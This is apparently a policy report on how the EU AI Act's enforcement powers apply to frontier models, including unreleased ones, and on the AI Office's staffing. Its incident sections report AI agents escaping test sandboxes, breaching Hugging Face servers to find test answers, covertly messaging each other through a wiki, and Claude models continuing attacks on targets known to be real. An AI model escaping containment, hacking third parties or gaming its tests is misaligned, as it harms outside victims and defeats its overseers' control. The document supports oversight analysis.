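The European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds for an evaluation. The Office can test a model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, if the answers to its requests were insufficient. It can also test a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, even if it hasn't sent a request first. In both cases, it must consult the AI Board. When the Office demands access, it must give reasons and a deadline.

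Article 92 mentions access to source code and access through an API, which lets software send questions to a model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the procedural rules for evaluations and fines, goes further. Under it, the Commission can ask for the model's weights, access to the computers that run it, and everything the company's own employees can see. Its evaluators may also inspect and alter the model's internal state while the model is running.

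This depth of access matters for addressing loss of control because evaluators who can look inside a model have at least some chance of detecting whether it has recognised that it is being tested.

The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the company could study the Office's tests and train its next model to pass them.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the past 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically exclude an expert, which is probably sensible, because many of the people who can test frontier models learned how by working with the companies that make them. The company can object if it thinks an expert isn't independent.

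Before August, the Commission depended on companies to cooperate voluntarily. It sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, The Next Web reports. The Commission is now building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and can fine a company that refuses it access.

### Orders to change or withdraw a model

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request three kinds of measure where "necessary and appropriate". It can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU. It can also ask the provider to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. These requests work as orders because the Commission can fine a company that doesn't carry them out.

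The first of these powers oddly leaves out Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. The Commission can order better copyright paperwork as soon as it finds a fault, but it can order safeguards against loss of control only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. If Heron's developer never assessed whether the model could escape, the Commission could fine it for breaching Article 55, but would have to test Heron before ordering safeguards under Article 93.

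The power to restrict or withdraw a model has no such precondition, so the Commission could in theory go straight to the most drastic measure. In practice, it would have to show a court that the step was proportionate, which would be hard without test results.

Even a withdrawal would remove Heron only from the EU market. The model would go on running in American data centres and inside the company that made it. If the danger is that Heron might copy itself to other computers, the order would help mainly by pressing the company to fix the problem everywhere.

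A company can avoid an order by offering commitments during the structured dialogue. If the commitments address the systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare the matter closed. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour, without a finding that they broke the law. Heron's developer might promise to keep the model away from its own security tools until outside evaluators had tested it. The Commission can reopen a closed fining case if the company breaks its commitments, the commitments don't work, the company supplied misleading information, or the systemic risk changes significantly.

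Commitments are probably the quickest way to put a safeguard in place, and they can cover details that no regulator would know to ask for. But the company writes the first draft, and it knows much more about its model than the officials negotiating with it.

### How large a fine can be

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €30 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €900 million. The €15 million maximum applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million.

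Under the current text of Article 101, a company that ignores a request for information or refuses access to a model faces a maximum fine of 3% of turnover or €15 million, the same as for breaching the main duties. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million, but those figures come from Article 99(5), which applies to AI systems, as Mondaq explains. A developer with €30 billion in turnover could be fined up to €900 million for misleading the Office about a model, compared with €300 million at the 1% rate.

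To fine a company, the Commission must find that it acted intentionally or negligently. A developer whose model escaped despite a careful assessment and good security might therefore not be fined. In setting the amount of a fine, the Commission considers how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and it must take into account any commitments the company made under the Code of Practice.

The ceiling is lower than the 6% in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and the 4% in its data protection law. A developer that expects a lead in AI to be worth hundreds of billions might accept a €900 million fine, but losing access to the European market would be harder to accept. Edwin Weijdema of the data company Veeam similarly argues in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* that an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a one-off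 penalty.

### The company's defence, and the courts

Before it fines a company, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. The response can be up to 50 pages, not counting evidence in annexes. The company can also see the documents the findings rely on. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the rest of the evidence unredacted, provided they don't pass on other firms' secrets. Neither they nor the company can see the Commission's internal papers.

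For other measures, Article 94 of the AI Act gives model providers the procedural rights in the EU's general product-safety enforcement rules. The Commission has to give its reasons and explain how to appeal. It must also give the company at least ten working days to comment before acting, unless the matter is too urgent.

The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, but each formal step restarts the five-year period. Suppose Heron's developer concealed a test result until 1 March 2027. The Commission would have until 1 March 2032 to fine it. If the Commission sent a request for information about the breach on 1 February 2030, the deadline would move to 1 February 2035. Further steps could extend the deadline to 1 March 2037 at the latest, plus any time the case spent in court.

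A company has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a binding decision, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges have unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase them. The decision stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it. In a dispute over withdrawing a frontier model, the ruling on suspension could decide the outcome in practice, because the model may well be obsolete by the final judgment.

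### Alerts, complaints and whistleblowers

Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the Scientific Panel can send the Office a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. A simple majority of the panel's members must support it, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). That means at least 31 of the 60 experts listed by the European Commission.

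The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider if the panel needs it for its work. An alert gives the Commission clear grounds for an evaluation but doesn't oblige it to act. However, the Commission would find it awkward to explain after an accident why it had ignored a warning from a majority of its experts.

Companies that build products on someone else's model have a right to complain under Article 89. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts complaints about any of the model provider's duties, including those on systemic risk. The complainant must identify itself and submit a reasoned, signed complaint. The Commission promises confidentiality, but a small software firm may still hesitate to report the supplier its product depends on.

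Other members of the public have a separate complaints tool, which covers only the AI systems the Office supervises. The European Commission tells people not to use it for breaches of Articles 53 to 55. A university researcher who found that a model could disable its own monitoring would therefore have no formal right to complain about it. The researcher could still write to the Office or to a member of the Scientific Panel.

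The whistleblower tool may be the most useful channel for learning about loss of control. The European Commission opens it to people with a professional connection to a provider, who can report anonymously in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. They may know about an AI model's blocked attempt to escape that the company had no duty to report as a serious incident. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower law has also protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act, as eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* had said it would. That protection is unlikely to do much for an engineer employed in San Francisco, who would have to rely mainly on anonymity.

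### Stronger powers over products than over models

The Digital Omnibus gave the Office a second set of powers over the AI systems it alone supervises, such as a developer's own chatbot. These powers are stronger in several respects than its powers over the model inside the chatbot.

| | General-purpose models | AI systems under the Office's sole supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for information | Provider must answer | Voluntary if simple, compulsory if by decision |
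| Inspection of premises | Not mentioned in Articles 91 to 93 | Yes, for premises in the EU |
| Penalties for each day of delay | No rate set | Up to 5% of average daily income or turnover |
| Ceiling for misleading answers | 3% or €15 million | 1% or €7.5 million |

During an inspection, officials can enter offices, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company obstructs them, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary. Some countries require a judge's permission first. A daily penalty for delay could reach about €4.1 million for a company with an annual turnover of €30 billion. Article 101 mentions such penalties for model providers in passing, but it does not set a rate or clearly give the Commission the power to impose them.

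The developers that matter most to loss of control have their main laboratories outside the EU, which limits the inspection power, but inspections might still help indirectly. The Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, but the Act covers models too, so records that officials copied while inspecting a chatbot could probably serve as evidence in a case about the underlying model.

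If a national authority can't finish investigating a high-risk AI system because it lacks information about the model inside, it can ask the Office to get that information. The European Commission's *Article 75* gives the Office 30 days to supply whatever the Office considers relevant.

### No licence before release

A provider doesn't need the AI Office's permission to release a model. The Office can examine a model before its release in some circumstances, but no rule makes the company wait for the result. The Next Web overstates the law when it describes American developers as facing "pre-release review" from Brussels.

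The Commission's closest thing to a veto is its power to order interim measures before it opens a case, under the procedural rules of July 2026. It can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The measures include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning the evidence points to a breach at first sight.

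This power could matter a great deal if Heron's developer announced a launch for the following week and a whistleblower sent the Office proof that the company had hidden an escape attempt. But companies may be able to challenge it. The Commission created the power in a regulation based on two provisions of the AI Act, one on how to carry out evaluations and the other on procedures for fines, and neither mentions interim measures. A company could argue that the Commission had given itself a power that Parliament and the member states never granted. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the regulation only allows it to do so sooner. No court has decided the question, and the first to do so might have to rule only days before a dangerous model is due for release.

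### What the Digital Services Act suggests about timing

The closest precedent is the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act against the largest online platforms, whose duties began in August 2023. Christoph recounts that the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but imposed no fines in the first year. The Commission issued its first fine, €120 million against X, in December 2025, about 28 months after the duties began.

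At the same pace, the first fine for a model provider would come around December 2028. The AI Office might be slower, because it has fewer experienced staff than the platform team had, and because US tariff threats could make the Commission cautious. It might be quicker if the case is about a refusal to answer a request, which is simpler than the case against X. Weijdema expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, as he says happened with the EU's data protection and cybersecurity laws.

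Christoph argues that the early proceedings changed how platforms behaved well before any fine, because companies that had treated the law as a formality saw that the Commission was serious. He gives no figures, but one case supports him. In April 2024 the Commission threatened to use interim measures to suspend a scheme in the TikTok Lite app that paid people for watching videos. TikTok suspended the scheme in the EU within days, and in August the Commission made TikTok's promise to permanently withdraw it binding. But TikTok lost little by giving up a rewards scheme in two countries, and an AI company would be under much more pressure to fight an order that kept its best model out of Europe.

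## Do the rules reach models that have not been released?

AI companies test and use their most capable models before anyone else can. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI used internally for six months before releasing it. Some models are never released. Staff may use them for legal work, for software development, or for designing and training the next generation of models.

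Models are probably hardest to control before release, when the company is still finding out what a new model can do and often tests it with some safeguards switched off. If models do more and more of the work of building their successors, staff may also lose the ability to check that work. Internal use matters for concentration of power too, since only the company's leaders and staff can use an unreleased model.

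The AI Act mostly regulates models that companies place on the market. Until July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computer systems, it was mostly specialists who asked whether the Act also covers earlier stages.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws, using a sandbox that was supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running on these models got around the controls, reached the internet and looked for the answers to their test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

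Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the incident to an autonomous AI system but did not identify whose it was. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

An internal research model did most of the damage. OpenAI had never intended to release it, and only a few employees used it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part. One agent running on it made a Hugging Face server execute code, and another copied private data to a public page. These smaller acts could matter in the legal dispute.

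The agents were trying to pass a test that may have been partly impossible. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed with each other during the breach were among those 198. At least one agent noted in its reasoning that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized".

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The company could still shut the models down, so this was not a complete loss of control, but it first had to realise that something was wrong. In late May an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June staff traced a security alert to the same kind of test and decided they didn't need to stop it. After reporting that it had shut down all work with the internal model's family, OpenAI found another version still running on 29 July.

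### Claude in other people's systems

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they had it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment.

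The three models involved behaved differently when they found signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real in all four runs and continued the attack each time. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but dismissed it, and published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

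Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model pursues something other than what people intend. "Operational failure" fairly describes how Claude reached the internet, since nobody had closed the connection. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which had worked out that it was attacking a real company.

Anthropic runs these tests without the safeguards it adds to its released models, to measure what the underlying model can do. It accepts that this is safe only if the test environment is properly contained. It now wants the outside firms that build these environments to apply the same stronger monitoring and security, and it has encouraged other developers to review their own tests.

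### How the Commission responded

On 30 July, Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quoted a complaint from the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, that Europe's response to the OpenAI breach "has been silence". The Commission's enforcement powers would not begin for another three days. On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, and that it might follow up more formally (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

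In August, the Commission sent leading developers requests for information about security in general, including whether models run in environments that the models cannot break out of. Commissioner Virkkunen explained this in remarks reported by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

Virkkunen made those remarks on 9 October, at a special meeting of the Scientific Panel that the European Commission called to discuss loss-of-control incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that she also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations. The experts warned that many incidents may go unreported and that more capable models tend to drift further from their design objectives, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a Euronews article.

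Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made the dispute with OpenAI and Anthropic public on 14 October. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the Office had sent both companies more specific questions the previous Friday, 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that the Office asked how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. The Commission received replies on 24 November, according to *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* from KultureGeek, a French technology site and the only outlet found to give that date.

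On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. That was still the position two days later, when Stanciuc (2026) covered the story in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

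Accounts differ on when the Commission first asked about the incidents themselves. Bloomberg's sources say October, but Virkkunen dated the specific questions to 6 November. The topics she listed in her October speeches match the August letters, so some of the October coverage may describe requests already several weeks old. KultureGeek reports two requests to each company, which would fit a general one in August and a specific one in November. Virkkunen spoke on the record about her own department, so November is the more reliable date for the detailed questions, though the Office may also have written in October.

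### The exemption for research and testing

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it is placed on the market or put into service. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reads this as covering everything from early experiments to the final stages of training. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model contains a similar exception, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97* shows. OpenAI could therefore argue that its internal research model was never a general-purpose AI model under the Act.

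Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He said lawmakers had never envisaged agents escaping during tests. Küsters reaches a similar conclusion in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written for the think tank cep. He argues that OpenAI had no clear channel for reporting the breach to the AI Office because the model was unreleased and the test was internal.

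Article 2(8) doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. The Hugging Face breach happened in the real world, but it was an accidental escape, so it doesn't fit that definition well.

Supporters of a broader reading rely on Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its release or use. The Code of Practice applies this duty to the model's whole lifecycle, including before release. The Act can also require companies to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk while they are still training it, which suggests that the law covers at least some of what happens before release.

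Under these provisions, a company that releases a model can't disregard what happened in the laboratory. If Heron, the invented coding model, broke out of a test in April 2027 and went on sale in June, its developer would have to address the escape in its risk assessment.

These rules don't settle what happens if the developer keeps Heron to itself. Article 55 applies only to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market. Pistillo therefore separates the duties that apply before a covered model is released from the question of whether the Act covers a model that stays inside the company. On a narrow reading, which excludes such models, a developer could have to report a minor fault in a model it sells to the Office in detail, but not a serious escape by a model it keeps.

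### Using a model is different from testing it

Companies use many of their unreleased models for ordinary internal work. Recital 97, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, says that the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes, but only if those processes aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.

Companies with frontier models can't rely on that sentence, because the next one says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, also excludes models with systemic risk from the internal-use exemption. However, the recital repeats the exception for models used before release for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. A company that uses its unreleased model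 to review contracts or maintain its website is no longer using it solely for these purposes.

The remaining obstacle is that the Act applies to models only when a company places them on the market, which requires supplying them for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. Pistillo argues that this could include a company supplying a model to itself. EU deforestation rules count use in a trader's own business as a commercial activity, and the Commission's guidelines give a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing on the market.

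That reading is possible, but the Act's wording elsewhere weakens it. The definition of putting an AI system into service expressly includes supplying it for the company's "own use in the Union". The definition that applies to models doesn't mention own use, which suggests that lawmakers left it out deliberately.

The wording on systems offers another route. If OpenAI let employees in a European office use an internal AI system, it could be putting that system into service in the EU. But this wouldn't help much with loss of control, because the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply to models.

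Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A developer could claim this exemption for a model that designs its successors, even though automated AI research is one of the uses of unreleased models that most needs outside scrutiny. The claim would be weak for a general model that the company also uses for many other jobs, but stronger for a model like OpenAI's prototype, which a few people used only for research.

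### Models already on the market

The Commission has a much better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol. The testing exemption only covers work on a model before its release. OpenAI (2026), in its first statement on 21 July, contrasted GPT-5.6 Sol with "an even more capable pre-release model", so GPT-5.6 Sol was apparently already on sale. The Commission could leave the internal prototype aside and ask whether OpenAI had properly assessed and secured the model it was selling.

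OpenAI could answer that GPT-5.6 Sol played a small part, which might reduce a fine but wouldn't remove the duty. It could also answer that customers never receive the version without its usual safeguards. That argument is weak, because signatories to the Code are supposed to test a model with few safeguards to learn what it can do. If such a test is dangerous, the company has to run it securely.

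The same argument may apply to Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had released by June. But Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April, so the Commission would have to establish whether the model was on the market at the time of each test.

Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This theory fits the text of the Act quite well if the company already sells the model, but the Commission would need a court to read the Act's scope broadly if the company was never going to sell it.

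### Does an escape change the answer?

A Commission official gave Euronews a different argument. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU.

Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes. The Act's wording favors his view, because placing a model on the market and putting a system into service both require someone to supply it, and OpenAI supplied nothing to Hugging Face. The Act also covers some foreign AI systems whose output is used in the EU, but a company whose servers are under attack isn't using the attacker's output in any ordinary sense.

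The Commission's position makes more sense as policy. Lawmakers wrote the research exemption so that companies could experiment without harming the public, and that reason no longer applies once an experiment damages someone else's systems. EU judges often interpret a law in light of its purpose, so the Commission could still win. But it would be asking them to decide whether the Act applies based on the effects of an escape, a test that Article 2 doesn't contain.

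The dates are another problem. The breaches happened before 2 August 2026, and until that date companies had duties but the Commission couldn't fine them. Both companies could object to a fine for something they did in July. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a poor risk assessment or weak security continued after 2 August.

Even if the Act doesn't cover the unreleased models, the Commission can probably ask about them. OpenAI and Anthropic provide other models with systemic risk, and must supply the information the Commission needs to check those models. OpenAI would struggle to explain how GPT-5.6 Sol behaved in July without describing the internal model whose agents shared information with it. Pistillo points out that both companies' Model Reports must also cover any planned use of other AI models in development, which gives the Office some information about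 models it may have no power to regulate.

### When the companies had to report

Under the Code, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after it learns that its model was involved. If the Code covers the Hugging Face incident, the deadline depends on what OpenAI knew and when:

| What OpenAI knew | Date | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Agents had been misusing an internal service, and someone had gained administrator access to it | 5 July | 10 July |
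| An alert had led staff to unexpected model behaviour in a test | 19 July | 24 July |
| Evidence connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach | 20 July | 25 July |

The last date is the most natural for the attack on Hugging Face. The first date applies only if the Commission treats the compromise of OpenAI's own service as a serious breach in itself, which is debatable because OpenAI had found no outside victim by then. If the compromise did count, OpenAI should have reported it by 10 July, the day before the agents first extracted confidential information from Hugging Face's servers.

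OpenAI seems to have contacted the Commission quickly. It made the connection on 20 July and went public on 21 July, and officials say it told them before the news came out. But a private briefing isn't necessarily the written report the Code requires, and neither side has published the date of a formal report. If OpenAI filed one on 25 July, an update was due by 22 August. The final report would have been due by 27 September if the incident counted as resolved on 29 July, when OpenAI shut down the last version of the internal model it had found.

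Anthropic had identified all three of its incidents by 24 July, which would make its reports due by 29 July. Officials say it informed them before it published its account on 30 July, but a notice sent that morning would have been a day late.

When reporters asked Virkkunen in November whether the companies had reported their incidents as required, she said yes. But she added that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and lacked an overall picture, partly because the companies don't always know what their agents are doing.

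In another OpenAI case, agents used a dormant German-language wiki for two months to pass messages to one another, leaving about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, although its leadership had known for weeks. The Commission has received an incident report but wouldn't say when it arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, so it's unclear whether any of the Code's deadlines applied.

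OpenAI filed a report without conceding that the Act covers its internal tests. The Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, so a company can report an escape and still contest the Office's authority over it.

Küsters wants the Commission to clarify, in the Code or in separate guidance, how companies should report serious incidents from tests before release. He points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on both test and commercial flights. Guidance would help companies that are willing to report, but it can't override an exemption in the Act. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, avoids much of this uncertainty by expressly requiring large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. Parliament and the member states would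 have to amend the AI Act to remove any doubt that the same duty applies in Europe.

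## Does the AI Office have the people and expertise?

To judge whether OpenAI and Anthropic secured their tests properly, the AI Office needs staff who can read the test logs, work out how a sandbox failed and tell a good explanation from a bad one. Few people can do this work, and AI companies pay them far more than the Commission does.

### How many people work there

In June 2026, Commissioner Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, A3. The unit checks how companies assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control. Most of its staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*.

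Press counts of the same unit are slightly lower. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave 36 on 28 July. A few days later, tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian report based on a Politico article, gave 37. By late September the New York Times figure was back to "about 40", according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Departures and unfilled posts could easily explain the difference.

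None of these numbers covers everyone who enforces the Act. Lawyers in the Regulation and Compliance unit (A2) work on the same cases, and other staff supervise AI systems.

The Office has grown, though more slowly than it planned. In December 2024 it had about 85 staff, about 30 of whom worked on implementing the Act, according to *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024). Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that by autumn 2025 it had more than 125 and wanted another 35 by the end of the year. That would have brought the total to about 160. In November 2025 it was planning to add 53 people, partly to centralise enforcement, according to *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Yet in August 2026 a Commission official put the total at around 145, according to *EU blir världens AI-polis*, from the Swedish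 business site Dagens PS.

An Associated Press story in Fortune (2026) said on 31 July that the EU was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These may be the safety unit's existing staff rather than new hires, because the unit is almost the same size.

The AI Office's next large intake of staff is due in 2027. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 contract posts, mainly in the safety and compliance units, for technologists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. The Commission is seeking experts on loss of control, model evaluation and the security of model weights, among others. But the posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget and its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment.

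### Why hiring is slow

Pay is the most obvious obstacle. Transformer found that the Office advertised lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 a year. These are good salaries in most professions, but technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that rigid pay scales leave the Commission little room to improve an offer for someone it badly wants.

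Hiring also takes months. Candidates for the 2027 posts had to fill in a form by 8 September 2026 and register separately in a general EU database. The Commission may then invite the best matches to a computer-based test and an interview, without committing to offer them a job. The European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026), a vacancy notice for a legal officer, also requires a medical check and a nine-month probation. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited.

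Successful applicants receive a one-year contract, which the Commission can renew up to a total of six years. A safety researcher who joins in January 2027 would therefore have to find another kind of post by January 2033 or leave, taking six years of knowledge about the companies with them. Jimmy Farrell of the AI policy organisation Pour Demain told Politico that the Commission needs to offer secure contracts and direct lines of communication as well as competitive pay. Secure contracts are probably the easiest of these to provide, because the Commission already employs permanent officials.

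The AI Office also accepts applications only from EU citizens, which rules out most British, American and Canadian researchers. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent is very small, and that many of these people move to the United States or prefer cities such as London, Paris and Amsterdam to Brussels.

The Commission also wants a balance of staff from the 27 member states. In its vacancy notice, it encourages applications from citizens of 14 under-represented countries, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, but it reserves no posts for them and promises to select on merit. Baneth doubts that any formal quota exists and suspects an unspoken political preference. Transformer reports that the pressure for balance has slowed hiring, but the citizenship rule probably does more damage because it excludes qualified people outright.

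### The senior posts

More than 100 days after the Office was set up, it had neither a head of AI safety nor a lead scientific adviser. Petropoulos and Reddel argued in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that the adviser was especially important because good scientists would be reluctant to join an office without a well-qualified leader. They also urged the Commission to consider candidates from outside its own staff.

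The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, so the Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, also ran it. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving EU official who had worked on telecoms policy, roaming charges and technology funding. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety, according to tportal.

Choosing an insider for this post is defensible, because the head of the unit has to get a case through the Commission's lawyers and political leadership, and an outside scientist might take years to learn how. But the technical judgement then has to come from the unit's staff. They include Simon Möller, who came from Google, and the early recruits included Jan Brauner from Oxford and RAND and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute.

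The Office has had trouble keeping such people. Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as a contractor, joined in early 2025 and has since left. Transformer found that at least two of the Office's staff moved to the UK institute in 2025.

The AI Office's lead scientific adviser is now Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford. Applications for the post closed in December 2024, and Verdict reported his appointment about 20 months later, when enforcement began in August 2026. The Office therefore oversaw most of the drafting of the Code of Practice without a lead scientific adviser. Abate works on verification, which uses mathematics to check that a system stays within set limits, even if it behaves partly at random. According to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*, he will support the Office's assessment of general-purpose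 models and its work on testing. His field is a good fit for loss of control, although large language models are much harder to verify than systems such as an autopilot.

### Outside experts

The Commission has found it easier to recruit advisers than staff. On 1 June 2026 it announced a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, who serve for two years. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) describes their backgrounds as frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and the effects of AI on society. The experts advise the Office and national authorities on systemic risks, which models the rules should cover and how to test those models. They can also formally alert the Office to a dangerous model.

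The panel has more members than the safety unit, and it gives the Office access to people who wouldn't take a one-year contract in Brussels. But its members don't run investigations. If one of them suspects that a company's test for deception is worthless, the Office's staff still have to obtain the data, repeat the test and write up a finding that will hold up in court.

The Commission can appoint outside evaluators to do the testing, and it doesn't have to pay them on its staff scales. It can hire specialists in sandbox escapes for one case and specialists in biological weapons for another. This works only if the Office employs people who know what to ask for and can recognise a poor test.

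Pisonero Hernández reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports the Office's parent department and that Anthropic has offered ENISA access to its Mythos model.

### The British institute and the companies

The UK's AI Security Institute had around 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them technical staff. The EU's safety unit had at most half as many technical staff a year later. The UK institute began with £100 million. Transformer cites an estimate of €46.5 million for the AI Office, made by the Centre for Future Generations, the think tank where Petropoulos and Reddel work. The two sums may not cover the same period, so the comparison is rough.

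The British government set up the institute to avoid much of the usual bureaucracy. It can pay above normal civil service rates and hire almost any nationality for many technical jobs. Because the institute has no equivalent of the AI Act to enforce, its researchers can spend their time studying models, while the Office's staff must also answer complaints, prepare cases and defend them. However, the Office can demand access that the institute has to negotiate.

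Petropoulos and Reddel had also cited the American institute as a model because it quickly hired the well-known safety researcher Paul Christiano. By November 2026, its successor had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). The successor receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. The AI Office looks fairly stable compared with the American institute, though it is weak compared with the British one.

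The gap between the Office and the companies is much wider, as the volume of material the companies produce shows. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. If 40 people at the Office did nothing but read those runs, at 20 each per day, they would need about 176 working days, or more than eight months. In practice, they would have to sample the runs or use AI models to do much of the reading.

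### How many would be enough

*EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026), a Czech summary, gives the starting point as 36 staff and reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts called for 160 by 2030 in an open letter. Dagens PS says supervising the most powerful models will probably take more than 150 people. Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted over 200 people implementing the AI Act as early as 2025.

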